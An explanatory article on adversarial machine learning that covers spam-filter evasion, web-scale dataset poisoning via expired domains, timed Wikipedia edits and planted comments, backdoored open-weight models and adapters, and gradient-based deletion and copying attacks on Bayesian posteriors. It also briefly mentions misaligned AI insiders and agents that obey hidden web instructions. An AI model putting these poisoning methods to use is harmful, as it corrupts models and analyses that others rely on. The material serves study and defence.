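# How learned models are manipulated through their training data and inputs, and why quick trust makes them easy targets

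## How a learned model forms beliefs, and where an attacker can reach it

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. A learned model, such as a spam filter, a credit score or a chatbot, gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Anyone who can alter those examples, or the inputs the model later receives, can therefore influence its output. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, traces these attacks to the "statistical, data-based nature" of such systems. Unlike ordinary hacking, they can succeed even when the software runs exactly as its programmers intended.

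Bayes' rule, the part of probability theory that covers how evidence should change a belief, gives the clearest view of how this happens.

### Belief as odds

Suppose a spam filter has learned from 200 messages, 100 that its owner marked as spam and 100 legitimate ones. For each word, the filter records how many messages of each kind contain it. "Prize" occurs in 40 of the spam messages and 2 of the legitimate ones. Then a new message containing "prize" arrives.

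The prior is what the filter believes before it takes the word into account. Half of the training messages were spam, so the prior is 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the observation. If the message is spam, the probability of seeing "prize" is 40/100, or 0.40. If the message is legitimate, it is 2/100, or 0.02. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, 20: the word is twenty times more probable under "spam" than under "legitimate". The posterior is the belief after the evidence, and Bayes' rule gives it in one multiplication:

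posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1 × 20 = 20 to 1

Odds of 20 to 1 are a probability of 20/21, about 95%.

Newcomers often confuse the 40% with the 95%. Most spam in this example never mentions a prize, but a message that does is almost certainly spam, because legitimate mail mentions prizes far less often. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002), the essay that made Bayesian filtering popular, gives a similar example: the word "madam" was uncommon in Graham's spam but never occurred in his real mail. The probability also depends on the prior. If only one message in ten were spam, the prior odds would be 1 to 9, the mention of a prize would raise them to 20 to 9, and the probability would be 69%.

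With several words, the filter multiplies their ratios. It considers only the words present and draws no conclusion from absent ones.

| Word | Spam messages with it | Legitimate messages with it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of spam, from this word alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 40 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 20 | 95% |
| today | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 1 | 50% |
| meeting | 2 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.05 | 5% |

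A message with both "prize" and "today" stays at 20 to 1. One with "prize" and "meeting" comes out at 20 × 0.05 = 1, or even odds.

Multiplying in this way assumes that words occur independently of one another within each class. This assumption is false for real text, which is why the method is called naive Bayes. If "winner" occurs in exactly the same 42 messages as "prize", it adds no information, but the filter still multiplies 20 by 20 to get odds of 400 to 1, and reports a probability of 99.75% when 95% would be right. A learner that counts repeated evidence as new evidence becomes too sure too quickly, and an attacker can easily supply the repetition.

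### Where the likelihoods come from

Graham spent about six months building spam filters from hand-written rules. A rule that looked only for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail, but the last few per cent of spam was very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate messages. He then counted the words in about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages and used the counts to compute a spam probability for each word. He found signs of spam he had not thought of, such as "ff0000", the web code for bright red, which was as good an indicator as any pornographic term.

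A learned filter calculates the ratio for "prize" from its training messages, so different messages would have given a different ratio. In the worked example, only two legitimate messages contain the word. If there had been four, the ratio would be 10 and the probability 91%. If there had been none, the likelihood under "legitimate" would be zero, and the filter would classify any message containing "prize" as spam, regardless of its other words. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes the usual fix, add-one smoothing, which adds one to every count so that no probability is zero. The worked example omits smoothing to keep the arithmetic simple, but applying it gives 41/102 against 3/102, a ratio of 13.7 and a probability of 93%. Graham used a cruder method, ignoring very rare words and keeping every word's spam probability between 0.01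 and 0.99. Both methods limit how much a few messages can affect the filter, so even the earliest designs included a decision about how quickly the filter should form beliefs.

In statistical models the hypothesis is often a number and not a class, for instance the effect of a drug on blood pressure. The statistician chooses the form of the likelihood, and the data then show which values of the unknown number, usually written θ, are plausible. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, write the posterior in a form equivalent to this one:

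log posterior(θ) = log prior(θ) + Σ log p(xᵢ | θ) + constant

Each observation xᵢ contributes one term to the sum. The size of that term and how it varies with θ determine the observation's influence, which is how far it can move the conclusion. Deleting an observation removes its term, and copying it doubles the term. The sum contains no information about who supplied an observation or why.

### Classifiers and language models

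Naive Bayes is a generative classifier, which means it models how each class produces messages and uses that to infer a message's class. Logistic regression and most neural networks that sort images or text are discriminative. They learn the probability of the class given the input directly, without a readable table of likelihoods. On a logarithmic scale, naive Bayes adds up a score for each word (about 3.0 for "prize", the natural logarithm of 20). Logistic regression also adds up scores, but it fits them jointly, so it can learn that "prize" and "winner" provide overlapping evidence. Both methods learn their scores from examples, so false examples shift the scores.

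Jurafsky and Martin point out that a language model is also a classifier, with the text so far as its input and every word in the vocabulary as a possible class. During training, the correct answer is the word that came next in the document, so nobody has to label anything. This makes it possible to train on a large part of the web, but it also means that nobody has checked most of the answers.

Language models learn in a further way that the spam filter lacks. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, but the model also adapts to whatever text it is working from, with its weights unchanged. Researchers call this in-context learning. After three English words, each followed by its French translation, a model will translate a fourth. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats the context as evidence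 about hidden "concepts", such as which task is under way. If x is the context, y the output and c a concept, then

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c, x) p(c | x), summed over the concepts c

Here p(c | x) acts as a posterior over concepts. Each line of context makes some concepts more probable and others less, and the output follows the mixture of concepts weighted by those probabilities.

The comparison with explicit Bayesian updating is useful but inexact, in ways researchers have measured. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits a model's error into two parts. One is the uncertainty that even an ideal Bayesian predictor would have, which shrinks as the context grows. The other is a "Bayes gap" between that ideal predictor and the trained model.

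A Bayesian who regards a set of examples as interchangeable reaches the same conclusion whatever their order, but language models often change their predictions when someone shuffles the examples. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) accepts that this rules out exact Bayesian updating and measures how far models fall short of it. The researchers gave two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, sequences of 256 zeros and ones and compared their predictions for the next symbol with the correct Bayesian ones. After the researchers mixed in a 1% uniform guess as a safeguard, the models' log loss was only 0.020 and 0.011 bits per symbol above the Bayesian ideal, which is very close. This is an easy setting, though, because a string of coin flips has a known right answer, unlike a web page about a disputed event.

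*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a different requirement, called the martingale property. Someone with coherent beliefs cannot expect to change their mind in a predictable direction, so a person who expects to be 80% sure tomorrow should be 80% sure today. The researchers had the model Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Settling is necessary for coherence but does not prove it, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The early drift matters for manipulation because the model's own guesses were enough to shift its probabilities, without any new fact about the question.

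Bayes' rule is a reasonable guide to which way evidence shifts a language model's beliefs, but it is less reliable for estimating how far. No one can inspect a language model to find the likelihood ratio it assigns to a given paragraph.

### Three points of attack

An attacker who wants the filter to deliver the "prize" message can change the data used to estimate the likelihood, the message itself, or the weight the filter gives to the message's source.

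Poisoning changes the training data. If an attacker gets "prize" into messages that the owner files as legitimate, the number of legitimate messages containing the word rises above 2, the ratio falls, and later spam that uses the word is more likely to get past the filter. Text planted in a language model's training data can influence the model in the same way.

An evasion attack changes the input and leaves the filter's counts alone. Adding the word "meeting" to the spam lowers the odds that it is spam from 20 to 1 to even. Every count is still correct, but the message no longer resembles the ones the counts came from. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, wrote that spammers can only add more innocent words or use fewer incriminating ones. With images, the attacker can change pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice.

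The clearest example of giving weight to a source is the whitelist, a list of senders whose mail a program accepts without filtering. *A Plan for Spam* favoured whitelists, mostly as a way to save computation. In Bayesian terms, a whitelisted address is evidence so strong that no word in the message can outweigh it. A spammer who can forge a listed address can therefore get through without changing the filter's word counts or the message's wording. A language model faces the same problem with retrieved pages, stored memory and messages from other programs. It has to judge how likely each source is to be truthful when whoever controls it would benefit from a lie.

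Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by whether they occur during training or deployment, and have no separate class for misplaced trust in a source. The closest is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a language model will later read. A separate class would still be useful, because the same false sentence can do no harm or a great deal, depending on how much weight the learner gives its source.

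### What attackers want and what they know

Some attackers want to damage a model's performance in general, which Vassilev and colleagues class as an availability breakdown. For example, the owner of a spam filter will switch it off if it throws away enough real mail. Stern, Mason and Shepherd, at Dalhousie University in 2004, put common English words into the spam used to train and test a filter. Graham-Cumming (2006) reports in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* that the filter's precision, the share of flagged messages that are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

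Other attackers want a single targeted error. A company might want a competitor's bid to land in a client's spam folder while the rest of the client's mail arrives as usual. A third aim is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. The filter might learn that any message with a certain odd string of letters is legitimate. Backdoors usually require the attacker to act twice, first on the training data and later on the input that carries the trigger. General damage shows up in an ordinary accuracy test, but a targeted error or a backdoor may leave the accuracy figure almost untouched. (Vassilev and colleagues also cover theft of private data and of models, which does not change what a model believes.)

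Whatever the aim, the attacker works within an attack budget, which is the number of examples, or the size of the change to an input, that circumstances allow.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows all of it, including the training data. Naveiro and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who knows the data, the prior, the likelihood and, when the target is a decision, how the decision maker values the outcomes. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to submit inputs and observe the results. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, like a spammer who has a copy of the filter software but not the victim's mailbox. White-box studies measure the worst case, so they can show that a weakness exists but give much less evidence about how often anyone could exploit it.

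Graham was confident early on because he wanted each user to have a filter trained on that user's own mail, so that spammers could not know which words counted in a message's favour. "Lisp", a programming language, occurred often in his real mail and never in his spam, so the word worked as "a kind of password" for reaching him.

### Why the benign-data assumption fails

The 95% figure holds only if new messages come from the same process that produced the 200 training messages. Statisticians call the usual form of this assumption i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that every example comes from one fixed source and no example depends on another. The standard checks rely on it too. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) points out that cross-validation, which tests a model on examples held back from training, estimates future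 accuracy only if future data resemble those examples.

The assumption is a fair approximation in many fields, such as weather forecasting, where a storm does not change course in response to a forecaster's model. It fails in spam filtering, because spammers lose money when filters improve and so change their wording. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of Bayesian approaches to the problem, attributes the failure to adaptive adversaries who alter data for their own benefit.

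*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) explains that attackers violate both parts of the assumption that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). The data are no longer identically distributed because attackers choose unusual inputs, and no longer independent because an attacker who finds one input that works can send it repeatedly. For example, if a filter misses 1% of spam in testing, a spammer who finds one message in that 1% can send it 10,000 times, and the filter will miss it every time, even though the test result was accurate.

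An obvious remedy is to include the adversary in the model, as Dalvi and colleagues did in 2004 by treating classification as a game. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) describes the steps. The classifier first finds its best rule for untampered data, the adversary finds the best attack on that rule, and the classifier then adopts the best rule against that attack. Each side must know all of the other's parameters, which is unrealistic when attackers try to hide theirs. The method also assumes clean training data, so it covers evasion but not poisoning.

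Explicit Bayesian models have the same difficulty, because the likelihood describes how honest data arise and is wrong for data that someone has selected. A statistician could add the hypothesis that someone has tampered with the data, but specifying its likelihood requires assumptions about what the tamperer would choose to do.

### The first attacks on Bayesian spam filters

At a 2004 spam conference at MIT, John Graham-Cumming of the POPFile project presented two attacks on the project's Bayesian spam filter. In the one that failed, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. The attack probably failed because a random word is usually either new to the filter or about as common in spam as in real mail, so it multiplies the odds that the message is spam by a number near 1.

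The other attack used feedback. Graham-Cumming again added random words to each message, but he also included a web bug, a remote image that notifies the sender when the recipient's mail program loads it. He used these notifications to train a second Bayesian filter to identify the added words associated with delivery. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter. The attack took too many messages to be practical, and blocking remote images defeated it.

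That February, a correspondent on a programmers' mailing list suggested getting the same knowledge more easily by collecting words from web pages and posts where the target's address appeared. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, replied that he had tried this. It was less effective than his own technique but practical, and around 40% of the uncommon words he found near his address were "pure ham", meaning they pointed only to legitimate mail. If the target had a public presence, an attacker could therefore find online some of the words that made up Graham's private password.

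Results also depended on the filter. In the same year, Wittel and Wu got spam past a different program, SpamBayes, by adding 100 random words or just 50 common ones. Critics objected that their test messages had unusually little of the header information such filters rely on.

People at the time called all of this "Bayesian poisoning", but both of Graham-Cumming's 2004 attacks are evasion in the terms used here, since they worked by changing the message. His 2006 article added a true poisoning attack. He took a filter that retrained itself on its own classifications and sent it spam messages whose body was a single random eight-letter word. Each one added to the total of known spam and so lowered the likelihood of every genuine spam word. In the worked example, 100 such fillers would cut the likelihood of "prize" under "spam" from 0.40 to 0.20 and its ratio from 20 to 10. In the experiment,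 341,700 fillers lowered the share of real spam caught from 99.80% to under 97%, and 101 of 3,417 real spams got through, which is more than 3,000 fillers for each spam delivered. Graham-Cumming noted that clearing rare words out of the database, or not letting the filter train on its own classifications, would easily stop the attack.

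## How an attacker's data gets into a training set

The poisoned spam filter learned from the email it received, so an attacker only had to send it email. Large language and image models learn from collections that other organisations assemble, and an outsider cannot choose what goes into them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noted that in hundreds of earlier papers, researchers had assumed an attacker could alter the data and had studied only the effects. They asked whether an attacker could do this in practice.

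How an attacker's data gets in depends on the stage of training. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, uses text or images from the web. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model with a smaller set of chosen examples, and many developers adjust it again using ratings of its answers. Some developers skip pretraining and download a model someone else has trained.

| What the developer uses | Who can write to it |
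|---|---|
| Crawled web pages | Site owners, and anyone who can post a comment |
| Wikipedia | Almost anyone, until an editor reverts the change |
| Datasets distributed as lists of links | Whoever controls the linked addresses on the day of the download |
| Labels and ratings | Contractors, users, employees, and AI models that act as graders |
| Downloaded models | Whoever trained or last modified them |

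### Datasets made of links

Many image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, because storing billions of pictures is expensive and republishing them raises privacy and copyright problems. Users download the pictures themselves, sometimes years later. Carlini and colleagues call the attack on such lists split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user can find different pictures at the same address.

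The attack relies on expired domain names. Owners rent their domains, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name. The new owner can then put any picture at the old address, and anyone who later downloads the dataset receives it.

The attacker can't change the captions, because they are part of the published list, so the attacker has to choose domains by their captions. To teach a model that a certain photograph shows an apple, the attacker buys domains whose captions mention apples and puts the photograph at each address. The model then learns that this photograph is likely to appear with the caption "apple".

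In 2022, 0.71% of the 408 million images in LAION-400M were on expired domains. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They responded with error messages instead of pictures, and counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned.

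The researchers tested the attack on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten target photographs, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset), then trained a model that matches pictures to words. The attack made the model give the intended wrong label to 60% of the targets. In a second test, an image generator's safety filter flagged 90% of the chosen harmless pictures as unsafe.

To see whether someone had already done this, the researchers also searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found no evidence of a real attack. In the dataset they checked most closely, the one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

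### Well-timed edits to Wikipedia

Developers train models on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. Vandalism on the site usually lasts only minutes, but an edit that is live when the snapshot reaches the article stays in the snapshot after editors remove it from the site. Carlini and colleagues call this way of poisoning a model frontrunning.

At the time of the study, Wikipedia made its English snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked through the articles in order of their ID numbers, at much the same speed each time, and Wikimedia published the start time. An attacker could therefore predict when a snapshot would reach a given article:

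predicted time = start of this snapshot + time the last snapshot took to reach the article

If the last snapshot reached an article 7 hours and 20 minutes after it started, the next one should reach it after about as long. The researchers estimated that an attacker could predict the time to within about an hour this way. About 32% of reversions on English Wikipedia took longer than an hour. Allowing for edits made too late or reverted too soon, the researchers estimated that at least 6.5% of malicious edits would get into the snapshot.

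The researchers estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, but add that rate limits and bans would stop anyone from editing on that scale. The figure is more useful as the chance that one well-timed edit survives. If the outcomes were independent, someone who made such edits to 20 articles would have about a 74% chance of getting at least one through. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the rate in the most exposed edition was 25.3%. The researchers calculated these rates from past editing records and made no edits themselves.

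### What maintainers have fixed

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the string. If a dataset's maintainer publishes a hash for each picture, users can discard any picture that no longer matches. After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes. The researchers also added an option to check the hashes to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

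The hash check protects only people who switch it on, and they lose data when they do. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. Most of the mismatches were probably harmless, since websites often resize or recompress pictures. LAION's maintainers made the check optional because, in the researchers' words, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

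For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed taking snapshots of articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. Editors revert about 50% of the bad edits they eventually catch within five minutes, and 90% within a day. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report a change to the snapshot procedure.

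### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia is a small part of what language models read. It supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset, while Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97%. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether an attacker could reach this larger body of text by posting comments. They estimated the chance of success for a randomly chosen page in three steps:

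- 3.4% of the 181,857 crawled pages they scanned had comments.
- When they replaced existing comments with their own text, 71.9% of the replacements survived the conversion from web page to plain text.
- 5.5% of the survivors passed Dolma 3's filters for format, language and quality.

Multiplying these gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%. Suppose an attacker wants 250 documents in the dataset, the number that Anthropic and its collaborators found was enough to plant a hidden trigger. At that rate, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. But most of those pages have no comments, so the attacker can skip them and try only the roughly 6,300 that do.

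Real attackers would have to get past spam filters, moderators and login pages, which the researchers avoided by working on saved copies of pages. Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's whole share, but an attacker would reach that figure only by commenting on every page that allows it. Advertisements failed as a route because the text that crawlers extract from a page does not include them.

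The team then trained small models on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When this text made up 0.001% of the training data, the largest model (1.3 billion parameters) preferred the favoured company in 63.7% of test pairs, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the figures were 53.6% and 51.3%. Comments can therefore plausibly reach a dataset and shift a raw model, but instruction tuning removed most of the effect before people would use the model.

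### Labels, ratings and recorded work

Later stages of training use less data, and fewer people can write to it, but each of those people has more influence. A contractor who labels spam as legitimate changes a filter's counts directly, without having to get past a crawler.

Users can also add data to a training set through feedback buttons. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts in the preceding winter to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting spam as legitimate. This is one of the few documented cases of criminals trying to poison a working commercial system.

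*Insider Training* (Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025) describes insiders, including employees and misaligned AI models, as the most capable attackers. One attack in the paper uses reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A corrupt grader can teach bad behaviour by giving it high scores, even if the training set contains no false documents.

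Developers also train AI agents on recordings of other agents doing tasks on the web. If a web page contains hidden instructions and the recorded agent follows them, training on that recording teaches the new agent to follow such instructions too.

### Campaigns aimed at crawlers

Poison Fountain, which launched in early January 2026, is an open attempt to damage AI models in general. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the project gives website owners links to hide in their pages. Crawlers that follow the links collect computer code with deliberate logic errors. An anonymous source told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies. Landymore wrote that it was unclear how many sites would take part, or whether AI companies could easily filter the material out.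 No public evidence shows that the material has reached a training set or made a model worse.

Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, which quotes *The Register*, says Anthropic's research inspired the project. That research gives the project limited support, because Anthropic used 250 documents to make models produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase, which is much easier than making a model worse at programming in general.

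Governments may have more patience and money. The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages, puts out millions of articles a year. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US research group, noted that the sites were awkward for people to use and suggested that they might be meant for AI crawlers. It called the practice "LLM grooming". The following month NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

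Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this interpretation in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025). In their test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claims were disputed. Most of the references came in answers to narrow questions that better sources had barely covered, and the researchers attributed them to this lack of alternatives. The wording of the questions probably explains part of the difference from NewsGuard's result, because NewsGuard built its questions around false claims it knew the network had spread and phrased some questions as a malicious user would.

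The sceptics have the stronger argument about training data, because neither group examined any. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a false claim can appear in an answer without having changed the model. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist whose invented web page turned up in chatbots' answers within 24 hours, too soon for retraining to be a likely cause. Nobody has shown that the Pravda network's material changed what a model learned, though the network publishes a great deal and some of it may well be in training sets.

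### Models that someone else has trained

An attacker can avoid crawlers and filters by poisoning a model privately and then offering it for download. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) lists this as one of the ways a backdoor can arise, along with poisoned web pages and users who accidentally include bad data.

Open-weight models are cheap to poison because anyone can download and modify their weights. In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and a security advocate at the software company Semgrep (TechNews, *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*, 2026), planted a backdoor in one. It took her about an hour and cost under $100 (Priyadarshini, *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, 2026). ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026) reports that she used ten malicious training examples and describes the result as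 remote code execution, which lets an outsider run commands on the victim's machine.

Unlike the campaigns aimed at crawlers, Paxton-Fear's test did change a model, but she controlled the training. The low price therefore covers only making a poisoned model. A criminal would still have to persuade people to install it, and the test did not measure how hard that is.

Other researchers have obtained similar results with LoRA adapters, small files that modify a larger model and that people share widely because they are quick to download. The security company AISLE, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, reports using them to backdoor five open-weight models. The models behaved normally on every other task in the test, but inserted a malicious payload whenever someone asked them to change the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Lelle (2026), in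 *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, backdoored a small model whose job was to detect malicious instructions, and its ordinary accuracy did not suffer. The trigger in training was a reference to one numbered internet standard, but a reference to any such standard set off the backdoor.

Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can each lead to remote code execution through coding agents.

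No one knows how many poisoned models are in circulation. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models (under 0.04%) on Hugging Face, the largest public library of models. That count covers harmful code packaged with a model, which scanners can look for as they would in any other software. It doesn't cover backdoors like the one AISLE planted, which are in the model's weights and contain no suspicious code.

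### Why developers' trust widens the exposure

A developer who downloads a dataset or model usually relies on its name, its popularity and a quick trial. The abstract of a November 2026 conference talk, published by the software security organisation OWASP (2026), compares this to installing an ordinary software package and includes the line "Almost nobody reads the weights." Reading them would not help much, because a model's weights are a very long list of numbers.

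A quick trial provides less evidence of safety than it seems to. Suppose one adapter in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that clean and backdoored adapters both pass the developer's tests 99% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.99/0.99, or 1, so the odds of a backdoor are still 1 to 999. A developer who feels reassured by the pass is trusting too quickly, because a pass would be evidence against a backdoor only if the tests happened to include the trigger.

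Even people with a reliable check often fail to use it. Two of the older face datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined came with hashes. For each dataset, they looked at the six most popular download scripts and found only one that checked the hashes.

Anyone who uses a dataset or model also relies on the people who made its sources. LAION-Aesthetics takes almost all its images from a larger LAION dataset, so a poisoned image in the larger one can reach people who have never dealt with its maintainer. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own computers to protect confidential records is still exposed, because an attacker can build the model to memorise those records and later reveal them.

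### How official guidance classifies these routes

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the model itself. For generative AI, it treats both as supply-chain attacks, a software security term for tampering with something the victim obtains from others. It also classifies attackers by what they can control. The buyer of an expired domain, for example, can change pictures but not their captions, and so controls some training data but not its labels.

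In May 2025, the US agencies NSA, CISA and the FBI issued the guidance *AI Data Security* with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and partners in Australia and New Zealand. It groups risks to data under three headings: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift, which is gradual and usually innocent change in the data a system receives. The guidance lists split-view and frontrunning poisoning as supply-chain risks. It recommends that organisations check hashes, and that those using another company's model ask for assurances about the data it was trained on. Those assurances are only as reliable as the supplier's own checks, and a supplier that trained on the open web would have billions of pages to check.

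## Steering a Bayesian model's beliefs and decisions by deleting or copying data

An attacker can mislead a statistical model by deleting some of the true records in its training set and copying others. The buyer of an expired domain and the author of a planted comment both add false material, but in this attack every remaining record is genuine, so checking each one against its source will reveal nothing wrong.

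Poisoning by deleting or copying data is easy to study in Bayesian models, because an attacker can calculate how each change affects the posterior. Analysts use these models to judge medicines, pollution and aid programmes, and someone often stands to gain from a different answer. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) presents attacks for any Bayesian model the attacker can sample from. The attacks target an analyst who assumes that nobody has tampered with the data.

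### The weighted posterior

Give each observation xᵢ a weight wᵢ. The weight is 0 if the attacker deletes the observation, 1 if the attacker leaves it alone, and 2 or more if the attacker adds copies. The log posterior becomes

log posterior(θ) = log prior(θ) + Σ wᵢ log p(xᵢ | θ) − log Z(w)

where Z(w) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. When every weight is 1, this is the posterior from the untouched data.

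Suppose five patients try a drug, and their blood pressure falls by 8, 3, 1, 0 and −2 points (the last patient's pressure rose). The analyst assumes that readings scatter around the true average fall, θ, with a standard deviation of 2, and starts from a flat prior, which favours no value of θ. The posterior is a bell curve centred on the average reading, 2. Its 95% credible interval, the range that holds 95% of the probability, runs from 0.25 to 3.75, so the drug appears to work.

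Now an attacker deletes the record of the patient whose pressure fell by 8 and duplicates the record of the patient whose pressure rose. The dataset still has five records, but the average fall is now (3 + 1 + 0 − 2 − 2)/5 = 0. The interval is as wide as before but runs from −1.75 to 1.75, so the data no longer support the drug.

### The attacker's problem

The attacker first chooses a target posterior, the one they want the analyst to end up with. In the drug example, the target could be a bell curve of the same width centred on 0. Naveiro and colleagues use the term "posterior attraction" for pulling the real posterior towards the target.

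Carreau and colleagues measure the distance between the two with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(target ‖ posterior) = E_A[ log target(θ) − log posterior(θ) ]

E_A means the average over values of θ drawn from the attacker's target. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In the drug example, it is 2.5 before the attack and 0 afterwards.

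The attacker looks for the weights that make the divergence as small as possible, within three limits:

- The deletions and extra copies together number at most B, the attack budget.
- No observation appears more than L times.
- Every weight is a whole number.

The limits on B and L represent the risk of getting caught, since an analyst is more likely to notice a dataset with many missing or repeated entries.

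### Which observations to change

Substituting the weighted posterior into the divergence leaves only two terms that depend on the weights:

log Z(w) − Σ wᵢ E_A[ log p(xᵢ | θ) ]

The attacker needs to know how this quantity responds to a small change in each weight, which is its gradient. The second term is simple, because its slope with respect to wᵢ is just −E_A[log p(xᵢ | θ)]. For the first, Z(w) is the integral of the prior times the weighted likelihoods, and differentiating its logarithm gives the average of log p(xᵢ | θ) under the current posterior, written E_w. Therefore

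gradientᵢ = E_w[ log p(xᵢ | θ) ] − E_A[ log p(xᵢ | θ) ]

The gradient compares how well an observation fits what the analyst currently believes with how well it fits what the attacker wants the analyst to believe. If it is positive, the observation supports the current belief more than the target, and the attacker should delete it. If it is negative, the attacker should copy it. These are the figures for the five patients, leaving out a constant that is the same in every row:

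| Fall in blood pressure | Average log-likelihood, current posterior | Average log-likelihood, target | Gradient | Best change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −4.60 | −8.10 | 3.50 | delete |
| 3 | −0.23 | −1.23 | 1.00 | delete |
| 1 | −0.23 | −0.23 | 0 | none |
| 0 | −0.60 | −0.10 | −0.50 | copy |
| −2 | −2.10 | −0.60 | −1.50 | copy |

The reading of 8 fits neither belief well, but it fits an average of 0 much worse than an average of 2, so deleting it helps the attacker most.

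For most models, nobody can write the posterior as a formula, so analysts use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which generates a long list of values of θ in which probable values appear more often. An attacker can use MCMC to estimate both halves of the gradient, by averaging an observation's log-likelihood over a list from the current posterior and again over a list from the target. Carreau and colleagues chose this direction of the KL divergence because its gradient can be estimated this way, whereas the reverse direction would also require a formula for the target.

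### Searching for an attack

If weights could be fractions, so that an observation might count 0.3 times, the problem would be convex. The objective would then have the shape of a bowl, without separate dips where a downhill search could get stuck. Carreau and colleagues prove this from the second derivative. When the weights move in some direction v, the objective's curvature is

curvature = Var_w( Σ vᵢ log p(xᵢ | θ) )

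This is a variance under the current posterior, and variances are never negative.

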